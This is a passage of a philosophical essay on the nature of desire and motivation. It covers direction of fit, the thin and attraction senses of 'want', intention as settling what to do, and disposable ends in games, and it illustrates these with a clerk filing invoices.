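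Nagel held that some desires merely follow from the fact that a consideration moved us, and it is less clear whether Smith's argument establishes anything he would have to deny. Critics pointed out that hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires. According to Holton, Smith replied by restating the Humean theory in terms of Davidson's "pro-attitudes". Holton warns that this makes the theory trivial if a pro-attitude is anything that gets a person to act. He thinks Smith must mean more than that, because Smith argued that no state could have both directions of fit. If the trivial reading were right, Smith could simply have classed such states as desires. But then Smith has to show that every action comes from a state with the features that distinguish desires, and Holton finds this far from obvious.

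Pettit had made a related complaint in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a short reply arguing that Smith had not settled the issue in the Humeans' favour. *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* (2019) argues that Humeans go wrong when they infer from a special feature of desires, such as their direction of fit, that nobody can be motivated without a desire.

These criticisms affect (D) only if we read it in a substantive sense. In the thin sense, (D) does not settle the dispute with Nagel in the Humean's favor, but when we ascribe a desire to the clerk, we still learn that she has the tendencies Smith describes.

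### Tics, nerves and functions

Philosophers who define desire by its effect on action have had trouble saying which tendencies count as desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins with the simplest definition, that to desire p is to be disposed to act in ways that bring p about. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, so on this definition she desires to stutter, which is absurd.

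The definition leaves out her beliefs. Smith has defended a better version, on which to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring p about. If the woman came to believe that speaking quickly made her stutter, she would feel no inclination to speak quickly, so she doesn't desire to stutter.

Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to the better version too. A nervous tennis player believes that if he serves in a certain way he will double-fault, and the thought unnerves him so much that he becomes disposed to serve in just that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will make him double-fault, although he very much wants to avoid one. The cause is his nerves, as it was for Davidson's climber. On what Smith (2013) calls the standard story of action, a desire and a belief must produce a movement "in the right kind of way", which rules out producing it through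 nerves.

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid Stampe's objection by appealing to function. On their theories, a desire for p is a state whose function is to bring p about, just as a heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to. The player's belief that he is about to double-fault may cause a double fault, but that is not the belief's function. This seems right, but it makes a desire harder to detect, because a state's function depends on more than what the person does or would do.

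Another objection applies to all of these theories, including the function theories. If McDowell and Scanlon are right that a judgement of what is good or obligatory can move people without any prior desire, then moving people may be one of the functions of such a judgement. The parent who judges that she ought to be at the school meeting may be disposed to do whatever she believes will get her there. Neither her dispositions nor their function would then show that she has a desire rather than a judgement.

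A Humean can use a general theory of belief to argue that no belief, even one about what is good, can move anyone by itself. Another reply relies on David Lewis's argument that desires and beliefs about goodness change according to different rules. Suppose that how much a rational person wants the invoices filed always equals the probability she gives to the claim that filing them is good. In standard decision theory, learning that something has happened doesn't change how much she wants it, because she had already valued it on the assumption that it would happen. So learning that someone has filed the invoices must not change her probability that filing them is good.

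A small example shows the problem. Suppose she gives a probability of one half to the claim that the invoices are filed and one half to the claim that filing them is good, and treats the two as independent. She then learns only that at least one of the claims is true. Her probability that filing is good rises to two thirds, since it is good in two of the three equally likely cases that remain. If she now learned that the invoices were filed, that probability would fall back to one half, but we have just seen that learning this must not change it.

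Some philosophers have tried to rescue the equation by reformulating it, and John Broome has questioned whether decision theory formalizes the right things. Even if Lewis's argument shows that wanting something is not the same as believing it good, it doesn't obviously show that a belief about what is good never moves anyone to act.

Smith had a more direct argument against "besires", states that are both belief-like and desire-like. He thought such a state incoherent because it would have to both disappear and persist when the person perceives that not-p. Holton replies that the two tendencies need not concern the same thing. Someone who believes that racism is wrong would give up the belief if she found good evidence that it isn't wrong, but the belief disposes her to bring about less racism in the world. Holton thinks this leaves Smith with an appeal to simplicity, that we can explain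 everything without besires. *How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* (2022) argues that this appeal has several problems.

The Humean reply that concedes the most is to add to the definition of desire something that judgements of goodness lack, such as a disposition to take pleasure in the outcome. The definition then covers a narrower state, which the clerk may not be in.

### What is left of direction of fit

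Sobel and Copp object to the phrase "a perception with the content that not-p" in Smith's definition. If having this perception involves believing that not-p, Smith has used belief to explain what a belief is. If the perception is only an appearance, his claim about beliefs is false. Drivers on hot, dry roads often see what look like puddles, but an experienced driver has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

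In another of their cases, Fred is sure that it won't rain and stays sure as black clouds approach, though he admits that it looks like rain. Similarly, no appearance would shake Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4. On Smith's definition, both states seem to be desires, though they are plainly beliefs. Sue, by contrast, supports the San Francisco 49ers only while they are winning. Her desire that they win disappears when she sees that they are losing, as a belief would, but while it lasts she does want them to win.

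Smith suggested that some awkward desires show up in betting, for instance in a willingness to buy a lottery ticket whose prize is the desired thing. Sobel and Copp reply that Sue wants her team to beat its opponents in a real contest, which no lottery could award her.

They also consider two repairs. The first requires that the perception count for the person as evidence that not-p, but to take something as evidence is already to have a belief. The second leaves open what kind of state the new one is, and counts the old state as a belief if any state with the content that not-p tends to end it. Then an intention to visit Paris would count as a belief, because a new desire not to go tends to end it. So would a desire to see Paris, because it tends to disappear when a person becomes content with never having seen it.

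Others have replaced tendencies with norms. Nick Zangwill proposed that a state is a belief or a desire partly because of what it would be rational to have or do in connection with it. Sobel and Copp object that this reverses the order of explanation. They say we hold beliefs to the standard of truth because of what beliefs are, just as we condemn murders because of what murderers do. Lloyd Humberstone, in a 1992 paper, appealed instead to a person's background intentions. Roughly, a believer intends not to believe p if p is false, whereas someone who desires p intends that p come true. This seems to require intentions too sophisticated for a shark. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) argues that Humberstone's analysis faces a problem similar to the one Smith's faces, and defends a normative account.

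G. F. Schueler, who answered Smith in a 1991 paper on pro-attitudes, has a different concern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he is among the philosophers who hold that a person moved by desire enjoys the thing or looks forward to it, while a person moved only by a judgement of goodness does not. If both people are trying to change the world, direction of fit can at most identify the wide class of pro-attitudes, not which of them are desires in a narrower sense.

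Together, the objections make it doubtful that a single test separates all desires from all beliefs. Sobel and Copp think a plausible theory could still define these states by what they do, but it would use many differences between the roles of belief and desire, including their roles in inference.

Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, offers a similar definition that avoids the problem with Smith's appeal to perception. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's relevant beliefs, perceptions and memories were accurate. He adds that a desire normally ends when the person believes she has got what she wanted. He does not first explain what a belief is, so the definition could not serve as a complete theory of the mind. But to predict what the clerk will do, we can rely on an ordinary understanding of what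 she believes.

### Wanting the end and being moved to the means

All these definitions assume that a person who wants something will be moved to do what she thinks will get it. Finlay, in *Motivation to the Means*, asks why. In his example, he wants a soda, so he puts coins in a vending machine. Thirst might explain why he drinks, but Nagel thought it mysterious that thirst could move anyone, even someone who understands vending machines, to put a coin in a slot.

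One explanation of why people are moved to take the means to their ends is that they are built that way. A desire for an end and a belief about the means may together produce motivation, or a second desire for the means, or everyone may have a standing desire to take the means to whatever they want. Christine Korsgaard objects that we can imagine a creature who works out how to get what it wants and is not moved by the result. If human beings differ from this creature only by good luck, we have not explained why taking the means is rational. She and Nagel conclude that something besides desire, a capacity to respond to reasons, must move us to take the means.

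Davidson's early account helps only where the means and the end are the same action, as when someone turns on the light by flipping the switch. But putting coins in a machine and drinking a soda are separate actions, and someone who wants the Chicago Cubs to win the World Series wants something that may involve no action of his own.

Finlay answers that Korsgaard's creature doesn't want the thing at all. He holds that to desire an end is to have some motivation to bring it about, and that this motivation consists in mental activity aimed at doing so. Being moved towards what one believes to be the means is therefore part of desiring the end. He finds a precedent in Hume, who thought that when a greedy person reflects that restraint would profit him more, he necessarily redirects his greed towards restraint.

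Plenty of people want to be fit, believe that running would make them fit, and never run. Finlay can answer this objection because he distinguishes being motivated towards an action from performing it. He can say that these people feel some pull towards running but a stronger pull towards staying on the sofa. The difficulty is that a very weak pull can look exactly like none. Still, if he is right, the link between ends and means holds for anything that has a desire, not just for humans. When someone shows no sign of motivation towards the means under favourable conditions, we then have good reason to stop saying that they desire the end.

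### Two people at one cabinet

Ruth and Owen are each filing half of a pile of invoices in the same cabinet. Ruth wants to keep her promise that the invoices will be in the archive by five. Owen wants the supervisor, whose door faces the cabinet, to see him working. Their actions look the same, but their desires lead us to expect different behavior from them if circumstances change.

| What happens | Ruth | Owen |
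|---|---|---|
| They find the next drawer locked | Looks for the key | Finds other work near the supervisor's door |
| The supervisor goes home | Keeps filing | Sits down |
| A colleague files the rest | Stops | Picks up another pile |
| Both come to believe, wrongly, that the archive has moved to the basement | Takes the invoices to the basement | Stays upstairs |

In the last row, Ruth fails because of her mistake, and we can predict how she will fail from her desire and her false belief together. The three-step argument shows only that Ruth and Owen each desire whatever they are pursuing. To find out what that is, we have to look at more than one afternoon's filing, or ask them.

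Suppose that Max also carries papers to the cabinet every day at two, purely out of habit. If someone moved the cabinet overnight, he might end up at a bare wall. Pineda-Oliva describes habits as fixed responses to a particular stimulus, whereas a desire can lead to very different behaviour in different circumstances. He adapts Warren Quinn's case of a man with a bare disposition to turn on radios, and imagines someone who is disposed to make his surroundings noisy. In a quiet room, this person turns on a radio, opens a window to let in the traffic, or starts singing. Because he makes noise in such varied ways, it is natural to say that he wants it.

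None of these predictions is certain. Ruth might fail to look for the key because she thinks the supervisor has taken it home, or because she badly wants to catch a train. So some other belief or a stronger desire can always explain a single failure. But if Ruth believes the key is in the next room, has nothing else to do, and still doesn't fetch it, and if she behaves the same way about the basement, it becomes hard to maintain that she wanted the invoices filed.

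### Where the predictions run out

The thin ascription identifies the result Ruth is pursuing, but not how far she will go to get it. She might search for the key for two minutes or for an hour. There may even be people, whom Pigden thought conceivable but weird, who take one step towards a result and have no tendency to try any other. Such a person desires the result in the thin sense, since she intentionally pursues it, but we could predict almost nothing about her from that. On Finlay's analysis, she would not desire it at all. We can use thin ascriptions to predict behaviour because most pursuit is more flexible than hers.

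Even when the predictions hold, we can't infer the source of the desire from them. Ruth would look for the key whether she had made a promise, feared for her job, or liked a tidy office. We could separate these cases by having the supervisor release her from the promise, but that would test for a further end, keeping her word.

Ascribing a desire in the thin sense also doesn't tell us how long it will last. When Smith says that a desire tends to endure, he means that it survives the perception that the world does not yet match it, not that it will last for any particular length of time or survive a change of instructions. Suppose that at two o'clock two clerks both desire to file the invoices. If the supervisor announced at three that she no longer needed them filed, one clerk would stop at once and the other would carry on to the end of the pile.

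The table also doesn't show whether the work *appeals* to Ruth, because her column is the same whether she enjoys it or finds it tedious.

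## What the narrower senses of desire add

In a first-person story in *Pleasure and Desire* (1969), Justin Gosling has worked in his room all morning and longs for fresh air and the smell of country flowers. As he gets up to go out, he receives a note from an acquaintance who relies on his company to ward off melancholy. The acquaintance is badly depressed and asks him to come round. With a sinking heart, Gosling gives up his walk and spends the afternoon trying to help. He thinks he could truthfully say afterwards that he had not wanted to make the visit at all.

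Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, imagines a reader who disagrees with Gosling. The reader argues that Gosling was free to take his walk but went to see the acquaintance instead, so he must have wanted to make the visit more than he wanted to take the walk. Both seem to be right, but they contradict each other if they mean the same thing by "want". Heathwood concludes that the word has two senses.

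Derek Parfit gave a quicker argument for the same conclusion. In his example, two friends are deciding how to spend a day together, and one of them says, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do". He adds that he wants them to do whatever his friend wants. He is easy to understand, but he seems to contradict himself unless "want" changes meaning partway through the sentence.

In the thin sense, Gosling's visitor wanted to make the visit, since he went on purpose. We could predict from this that he would take another road if the usual one were closed. But the walk attracted him in a way that the visit did not, and the thin sense leaves out this difference.

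### Two senses of "want"

Philosophers have given the two senses many names. G. F. Schueler calls the thin one the "philosophers' sense". He contrasts it with a more ordinary sense, in which we can examine our desires, compare them with the law or etiquette, and decide not to act on even a strong one. Heathwood thinks it unfair to say philosophers invented the thin sense, because the imagined reader's reply to Gosling comes naturally to people who have never studied philosophy.

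Melinda Vadas distinguishes affective desire from non-affective desire, which is desire in the thin sense. Someone who affectively desires a pizza already feels something at the thought of having one, and in a way "predicts" how she will feel when she has it.

Wayne Davis distinguishes "appetitive" desires from "volitive" ones. We find the objects of appetitive desires appealing and view them with pleasure. Volitive desires rest on reasons and respond to our value judgements, and anyone who intends to do something has a volitive desire to do it. Davis adds that appetitive desires influence volitive ones but not the other way round. The visitor's longing for a walk could have led him to decide on one, but deciding to make the visit did not make it appealing.

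Schapiro (2014), in *What are Theories of Desire Theories of?*, distinguishes a "placeholder" sense of desire from a "substantive" sense. The placeholder sense is the thin one, and a theory of desire in that sense is really a theory of how to explain actions. A theory of desire in the substantive sense has to explain how we can be passive towards our own motivation. The visitor did not choose to long for the walk and could not have stopped by deciding to. Yet the longing was his own, and he had to take it into account when he made up his mind.

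Schapiro's later book *Feeling Like It* (2021) offers a solution. Schapiro holds that when we feel like doing something, we are aware of an "inner animal", an instinctive part of ourselves that is already pursuing its goal, and we then must decide what to do about it. Russell (2022), in a review of the book, doubts that the inner animal can play the role Schapiro gives it. Schapiro allows that someone might turn a thirst for revenge into a heart-rending ballad. But if any outlet will do, the inclination seems to supply only energy, whereas the visitor longed for a walk in particular.

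*Wanting and Willing*, by Marcus, also gives the phrase "feeling like it" a central role, holding that the strength of a desire in the narrow sense corresponds to how much we feel like doing the thing. We can be wrong about such desires. Suppose a diner orders lamb biryani because the prospect of it excites him more than anything else on the menu. It tastes exactly as he remembers, but he doesn't enjoy it. Marcus thinks the diner was mistaken in believing that he wanted it. This is debatable, since people often get just what they wanted and find it disappointing. But nobody could make this mistake about desire in the thin sense, in which ordering the biryani on purpose is enough to count as wanting it.

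### Two ways to measure a desire

Heathwood calls the two senses "behavioral desire" and desire in the "genuine-attraction sense". Behavioural desire is close to the thin sense, although it also covers dispositions that a person never acts on. The attraction sense covers more than bodily urges, since people are attracted to getting a job offer or seeing their candidate win an election. He thinks that being attracted to something is a different way of relating to it, not just a behavioural desire with a feeling added.

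In the behavioural sense, a person's choices determine how strong her desires are. If she has five options, she most wants the one she would choose, then the one she would choose if the first were unavailable. These choices only rank her desires, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, given enough of a minimally rational person's preferences, decision theorists can also work out how much she prefers one thing to another.

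The usual method uses gambles. Suppose the visitor ranks the visit above the walk, and the walk above staying at his desk. Suppose also that he is indifferent between a certain walk and a gamble with a 70% chance of the visit and a 30% chance of the desk. If we give the visit a value of 1 and the desk a value of 0, the walk has a value of 0.7.

In the attraction sense, the strength of a desire is how much the thing appeals to the person. The walk now ranks first, and the visit has no appeal.

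The two measures can also differ when duty is not involved. In an example of Fred Feldman's that Heathwood discusses, Lois is at a museum when she hears another visitor remark how horrible it would be to be eaten by one of the dinosaurs. Lois doesn't want to be eaten either, and she would choose not being eaten over almost anything else she wants that day, so her behavioural desire is very strong. But she knows that dinosaurs are extinct, and she feels nothing about the matter. Heathwood argues from such cases that only attractions bear on how well a person's life is going.

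Hume's remarks on "calm and violent passions" suggest there might be just one kind of desire with two magnitudes, its influence on the will and its violence. The visitor's desire to make the visit would then have great influence and no violence. Heathwood thinks it doesn't matter which description we choose, as long as either magnitude can be zero. If he is right, Gosling and the imagined reader are reporting different magnitudes and need not disagree about anything that happened that afternoon.

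### What attraction might consist in

The walk attracted the visitor and the visit did not. Theories of desire in a substantive sense give several incompatible accounts of what this attraction is.

On the simplest pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be the case, and displeasure in its seeming not to be. Galen Strawson supports a theory of this kind by imagining creatures that can feel but have no disposition to act, and that would still seem to desire what would please them. The main difficulty is that pleasure often seems to result from getting what we want. If a football supporter is delighted by a win because she wanted her team to win, it seems backwards to explain her wanting by her disposition to be delighted.

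In *Pleasure and Desire*, a blog post about his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, Carruthers argues that philosophers who explain pleasure by desire have it backwards. People often take pleasure in finishing an onerous task, for example, without wanting the task to continue or wanting another one. In his view, when we imagine doing something, our brains respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how we represent it. A desire, on this view, is a representation of an action or outcome that includes pleasure. This partly meets the difficulty, because the supporter feels pleasure when imagining the win, before there is a result to enjoy.

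Carruthers also believes that pleasure can be unconscious, so the visitor's sinking heart may not prove that the visit held no attraction for him. But Carruthers does not need a hidden attraction to explain why the visitor went. Carruthers (2025) agrees with common sense that goals and intentions form a category distinct from both desires and beliefs.

Other philosophers explain desire in terms of goodness. Socrates may have thought that to want something is simply to believe it good. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to *appear* good, which can differ from believing it good. Someone may believe that an early night would be good for her even though it doesn't seem good to her at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a puzzle about rats, which seem to want to get away from cats but probably don't represent anything as good. If rats can have desires without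 representing anything as good, it is unclear why people should be different.

Another objection, from Alex Gregory, is that appearances tend to persist whatever other people tell us, as a stick in water goes on looking bent, but desires often change in response. Gregory (2017), in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, recalls that trailers made *Conan the Barbarian* look thrilling and *The King's Speech* excruciatingly dull. Reviewers and friends told him that *Conan* was terrible and *The King's Speech* fantastic, and his desires followed their advice rather than the trailers. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, replies that Gregory overestimates how sensitive desires are to evidence, and that the appearance theory explains their actual sensitivity better than Gregory's view does.

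Gregory himself holds that to desire to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it, meaning something that counts in favour of doing it. Milona, in a review of Gregory's *Desire as Belief* (2021), sets out one of the main arguments for this view. Only desires can motivate people, and people's beliefs about their own reasons can motivate them, so those beliefs must be desires. If the argument works, it removes much of the dispute between Nagel and the Humeans. The clerk's belief that she owes it to her supervisor to file the invoices moves her, and it would also be a desire.

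In a 2024 book, Allan Hazlett also defends the idea that desires have accuracy conditions, meaning that they can be right or wrong about something (reported in Gregory 2026, *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*).

T. M. Scanlon argues that a person desires something in the "directed-attention" sense if considerations that seem to favour it keep drawing her attention. His example is his own desire for a new computer. He pores over the advertisements in the newspaper every Tuesday, even though he judges, on reflection, that he has no reason to buy one.

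The Stanford Encyclopedia challenges the idea that only attention to reasons counts toward desire. If Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, she also notices people who are talking about the game and chances to hear the score. Gregory adds that how often a desire comes to mind is a poor guide to its strength. He wants to avoid torturing people much more than he wants bacon sandwiches, but he thinks about the sandwiches far more often.

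Timothy Schroeder draws on neuroscience to argue that a single brain structure, the reward system that releases dopamine, is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and shifts of attention that we associate with desire. Carolyn Morillo had identified the activity of this system with pleasure. Schroeder disagrees, and some evidence supports him. For example, rats that have lost their reward systems still seem to enjoy tastes. He thinks the system's output is a kind of unconscious learning, in which rewards shape what an animal tends to do later. On his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this learning.

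An advantage of Schroeder's theory is that it allows a desire to stay equally strong while its signs come and go. A parent does less for her child when half asleep than when wide awake, but she wants the child to do well just as much. But the theory also implies that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or being inclined to do anything about the weather. This is hard to accept unless we think science can overturn what seems obvious about desire, as it overturned the idea that whales are fish.

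### The man who turns on radios

Quinn imagined being the man with a bare disposition to turn on radios, and could not see how it gave him any reason to turn one on. Heathwood calls this man Radio Man. In the behavioural sense, Radio Man wants the radios on, but he seems to lack something that people with ordinary desires have, and the theories differ over what it is.

Heathwood thinks the narrower sense of desire adds enthusiasm. In his view, Radio Man turns on radios without enthusiasm, just as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, wins games without it, and neither is any better off for succeeding.

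Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, draws on Anscombe to suggest a different answer. To understand someone's desire, we need a "desirability characterization", a description that lets us see what the person finds desirable about the thing. If someone claims to "want" a saucer of mud and can tell us nothing more, we are baffled. But Platts doesn't require people to have the description ready. He imagines an outsider who lives among people with unfamiliar customs and begins to feel moved to join in, perhaps by polishing the car on Sunday mornings, before he can explain the appeal. The outsider sees the polishing as somehow desirable, and Platts thinks many of us are in the same position with many of our own desires. Radio Man is not in that position if nothing about a playing radio strikes him as desirable, even in a way he can't put into words.

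Gregory would say that Radio Man lacks a belief. He suggests that a motive unaffected by what a person thinks she has reason to do may be a drive or compulsion rather than a desire.

Milona's variation on Davidson's man with a yen to drink paint helps decide between these answers. The man is hot and tired from working in the sun, and he sees a vat of creamy red paint that reminds him of a strawberry smoothie. He knows it would taste awful and is convinced that he has no reason to drink it, but he still feels strongly inclined to. His inclination makes sense in a way that Radio Man's does not, although neither of them believes he has a reason. So Radio Man's inclination seems to make no sense because nothing appears appealing to him, not because he lacks a belief about reasons. Gregory could reply that the man is merely thirsty, or in a state that resembles desire but isn't one. Milona points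 out that thirst is a bodily feeling, whereas this man is responding to how delicious the paint looks.

Hunter, in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, rejects the assumption behind all these answers that wanting is a state of mind. In his view, to want something is just to lack and need it, as when we say that a wheel wants greasing. What a thing needs depends on what it would take to be a good thing of its kind. Sarah can want protein without knowing it or being at all disposed to get any. People act on their wants only when they know, or at least believe, that they have them, just as they act on other facts. Radio Man doesn't need the radios on, so on this view he doesn't want them on, even though he switches them on.

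Hunter's account explains why we sometimes discover what we want by learning what is good for us, but it does little to explain what moved someone to act. On this account, if a good clerk would have these invoices filed by five, our clerk wants them filed even if she has forgotten they exist.

### The visitor and the clerk

All of these theories can allow that the visitor wanted to take his walk, though we would need to know more about him to apply Schroeder's. They disagree about the visit and about the clerk in the opening example.

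| What desiring consists in | Does the visitor want to make the visit? | Does the clerk want to file? |
|---|---|---|
| Being in whatever state moves one (thin sense) | Yes | Yes |
| Felt attraction | No, unless the thought of staying away repels him | No, unless the thought of leaving the work undone repels her |
| Its appearing good | Probably | Doubtful |
| Believing one has a reason | Yes | Yes |
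| Directed attention | No, if his mind stays on the walk | No, if her mind is on going home |
| Reward-based learning | The story doesn't settle it | The story doesn't settle it |
| Lacking what one needs | Yes, if a good friend would go | Yes, if a good clerk would file them |

The exceptions in the second row come from Heathwood, who treats guilt as a kind of reverse attraction. On his view, someone who would feel ashamed of taking the last slice of pizza has a genuine desire not to take it. Gosling said only that the visit had "no appeal for me, no interest or excitement", not how he would have felt on the walk with the note in his pocket.

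The visitor and the clerk differ most clearly in the third row. The visitor can dread the afternoon even while the prospect of comforting a depressed man strikes him as good. The clerk may judge that she ought to do as her supervisor asks, but the filing itself would rarely *look* good to her.

The thin sense and Gregory's theory lead to the same verdicts here, but for different reasons. In the thin sense, the clerk wants to file because something is moving her to do it. On Gregory's theory, she wants to because she believes the request gives her a reason, and she would still want to if she were too tired to get up from her chair. If the supervisor withdrew the request and she saw no other reason to file, she would stop wanting to as soon as she heard.

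To apply Schroeder's theory, we would need to find out whether getting the invoices filed acts as a reward for the clerk, for instance by making her more likely to repeat whatever worked, without her noticing. We couldn't learn this by watching her for one afternoon or by asking her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes holistic theories, under which a person desires something if she has enough of the usual features of desire. The visitor is disposed to act and probably sees the visit as good, but he takes no pleasure in the prospect and his attention is elsewhere. A holistic theory can explain why people disagree about his case, because it leaves vague how many features are enough.

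### What "I don't want to" reports

Much of the case for a narrower sense has so far rested on how people talk. Gosling said that he didn't want to make the visit, and the clerk would say that she doesn't want to file. Gregory (2017), in *How Verbal Reports of Desire May Mislead*, argues that such remarks don't show that anyone acts without desire. He defends this by appealing to two facts about conversation, without relying on the thin sense.

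"I don't want to" is ambiguous. If you ask a colleague whether she wants you to have your office repainted and she says she doesn't, she probably means she has no desire either way. But someone who says "I don't want to visit the dentist" usually means he wants *not* to go. We can tell because he might say he *really* doesn't want to, which can't mean that his lack of desire is very strong. He can want not to go and still want to go for the sake of his teeth.

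We also rarely mention desires that are weak or obvious. We have a vast number of desires. You may, for example, have a weak desire to become a hermit because you would get no more emails. So if you say that you want to do something, people will assume that the desire is strong or notable in some other way. For the same reason, you can deny wanting to go to work when you mean only that you don't enjoy it. If pressed, you would admit that you want to go in order to pay the rent.

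Gregory's explanation works well for people who don't want to get out of bed, take foul-tasting medicine or see the dentist. Someone who insists that she doesn't want to go to the dentist may still tell the taxi driver, "I want to go to the dentist please". The explanation also works for the hero who says that he didn't want to stand in front of the bullet but did so out of duty. He certainly had a desire not to be shot, which is compatible with a desire to do his duty.

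It even seems to work for Parfit's sentence. The friend who says "I don't want us to do what I want us to do" may mean that he wants them *not* to do it, because he would rather please his companion. He would then have two conflicting desires, and "want" could mean the same thing both times. So Parfit's sentence is weaker evidence for two senses than it first appears.

Gosling's case is harder to explain away. Gregory can say that Gosling both wanted to make the visit and wanted not to. But Gosling also said that the visit had no appeal for him, which doesn't mean that staying away appealed to him. Gregory can accept this, because he doesn't think that desire requires appeal. But then Gosling lacked something in the case of the visit that he had in the case of the walk, whether or not we call it a desire.

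Milona describes a person whose remarks fit Gregory's explanation even less well. Cassandra asks Kunal whether he wants to help at the soup kitchen. He answers that he is exhausted and doesn't much want to, but that he thinks he has most reason to help, so they should go. Kunal implies that he has a weak desire to help rather than none, and says that something else is his main reason for going. He also isn't leaving out something too obvious to mention, since he has just told Cassandra what moves him.

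If the kitchen closed early, Kunal might tell his partner that evening that he had wanted to help but couldn't. Gregory could argue that one of Kunal's two remarks must be misleading. Milona finds it more natural to suppose that Kunal used "want" in a narrow sense with Cassandra and in a broad sense at home, and that both senses are common in everyday speech.

Gregory's points also apply less easily to the clerk who has already resigned and stays only because she promised. Suppose she has nowhere to be and doesn't mind the work. If she says "I don't particularly want to do this, but I said I would", she isn't reporting a desire not to file, because she has none. We also can't assume she is leaving out an obvious desire for her wages, since they are already in the bank. Gregory can still say that she desires to file because she believes her promise gives her a reason to. But that follows from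 his theory of desire, and someone who doubts the theory can take her at her word.

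## Taking on an end without wanting it

Suppose the clerk who has resigned says, "I've taken this job on, but I don't want the invoices filed." She could mean three things, and only two of them can be true while she is filing them on purpose.

She might mean that she has no desire to get the invoices filed even in the thin sense, which is impossible by definition. She might mean that having them filed doesn't appeal to her, which is true of much of what people do. Or she might mean that she has no final desire to have them filed, which is also common. In that case, she is filing them only because she promised, and she would stop if the supervisor released her from the promise.

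A lack of appeal and a lack of final desire don't always go together. A retired engineer sends money every year to maintain a distant well. The thought of the well doesn't appeal to him, but he has no further purpose in paying for it. A card player, by contrast, may long to win a trick that won't matter to her in ten minutes.

The clerk chose to file the invoices, so she wanted to file them in the thin sense. It is a mistake to conclude that she must have cared about the invoices all along, because that would take a final desire. The opposite mistake is to conclude that she has no desire to do the work because it bores her, and that people can therefore act without desire. Her boredom shows only that the work doesn't appeal to her.

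### Settling what to do

Something did change when the clerk agreed to file the invoices, even if the work appealed to her no more than before. Davidson's early account explains little about this change because, as Ferrero points out, it deals mainly with the step from having a reason to starting to act. In one of Davidson's examples, a queen pours poison into a king's ear and then has nothing left to do. But filing takes an hour, and the clerk has to keep at it, fit it around her other tasks and remember where she left off.

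Michael Bratman gave the best-known account of this side of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He held that intentions are pro-attitudes that we can't reduce to desires and beliefs. A desire may influence what someone does, but an intention normally controls it. On Monday, the clerk would like to do the filing on Friday afternoon, but she would also like to see a film then, and she is still weighing the two. Once she intends to file, she has settled the question, and she doesn't usually reopen it at lunchtime on Friday just because the film still appeals to her.

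Her intention also gives her new problems to solve. She has to find out who has the key to the cabinet, and she has to turn down invitations that clash with the filing. Merely wanting to do the filing wouldn't require either of these. She can want to be at the cabinet and at the cinema at three o'clock without being confused, but if she knows she can't do both, it makes no sense for her to intend both.

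An intention seems to be more than the strongest of several competing desires. Suppose the clerk has two equally urgent piles of invoices and doesn't care which she does first. She picks the one on the left. Neither pile has become more attractive, but she now fetches the folders for the left-hand pile and would think it silly to switch halfway through. A Humean could reply that picking the pile gave her a slight new desire to finish it. Still, we can explain what she does without supposing that the left-hand pile ever attracted her more.

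Vogelmann (2021), in *Willing and Wanting*, also treats intentions as plans. A plan specifies a goal and a strategy for reaching it, and the agent carries it out when the time comes unless she has forgotten or revised it. On either account, a person can adopt an end that doesn't appeal to her and that she doesn't want for its own sake. But she may also intend to do something she has long wanted for its own sake, so we can't tell from her intention alone whether she would drop it if her original reason disappeared.

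### Ends that last as long as a game

People take on ends most quickly when they play games. In *Games and the art of agency*, Nguyen describes friends who open a new board game and learn from the rules that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. None of them cared about green tokens five minutes earlier, but during the game a rival's lead can make a player sweat. Afterwards, they put the tokens away and lose all interest in them. Nguyen calls such ends *disposable ends*.

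Nguyen builds on Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A marathon runner doesn't take a taxi to the finish, because she has little interest in getting there except by running. Some people play because they want to win, or want what winning brings, such as money or honour. In what Nguyen calls *striving play*, people take up an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle.

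Nguyen argues from his own life that someone can try hard to win without really wanting to win. He and his wife took up racquetball for their health and enjoyment, and during a game he does his best to beat her. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, someone who wanted above all to win would accept, but he could reasonably refuse, because the lessons would make the games one-sided and spoil them.

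Players in this frame of mind have to stop thinking about their larger purpose while they play. A friend of Nguyen's was losing badly at Monopoly to his ten-year-old son. Whenever the father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him cash so that he could go on beating him. The boy saw that the fun would stop when he won, but he missed that a player who kept reminding herself that she wanted only the struggle would have a reason to put off winning and could never try wholeheartedly. So Nguyen thinks that during the game, winning has to be something very much like a final end for her.

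This makes it harder to say what a final desire is. The player seems to want the tokens for their own sake if we go by what guides her thoughts, since she isn't thinking of anything beyond them. But she doesn't if we go by what her pursuit depends on, since she will stop caring about the tokens when the game ends. To tell whether someone would keep pursuing an end after losing her reason for taking it on, we need to know what the pursuit depends on. Nguyen's refusal of the lessons is good evidence about what his pursuit depends on, because he makes that decision outside the game.

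Camp objects that disposable ends aren't unusual, since we regularly take up hobbies such as knitting, kickboxing or cooking for our health or to meet people. Nguyen, in *Games Unlike Life*, replies that games are distinctive in how they regulate the flow of reasons between the game and the rest of life. The clerk's filing isn't separated from the rest of her life in this way. She can think about her wages or her promise the whole time and file just as well. She need not get absorbed in the work, and the end she has adopted doesn't grip her as the tokens grip the player.

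### Acting on someone else's goal

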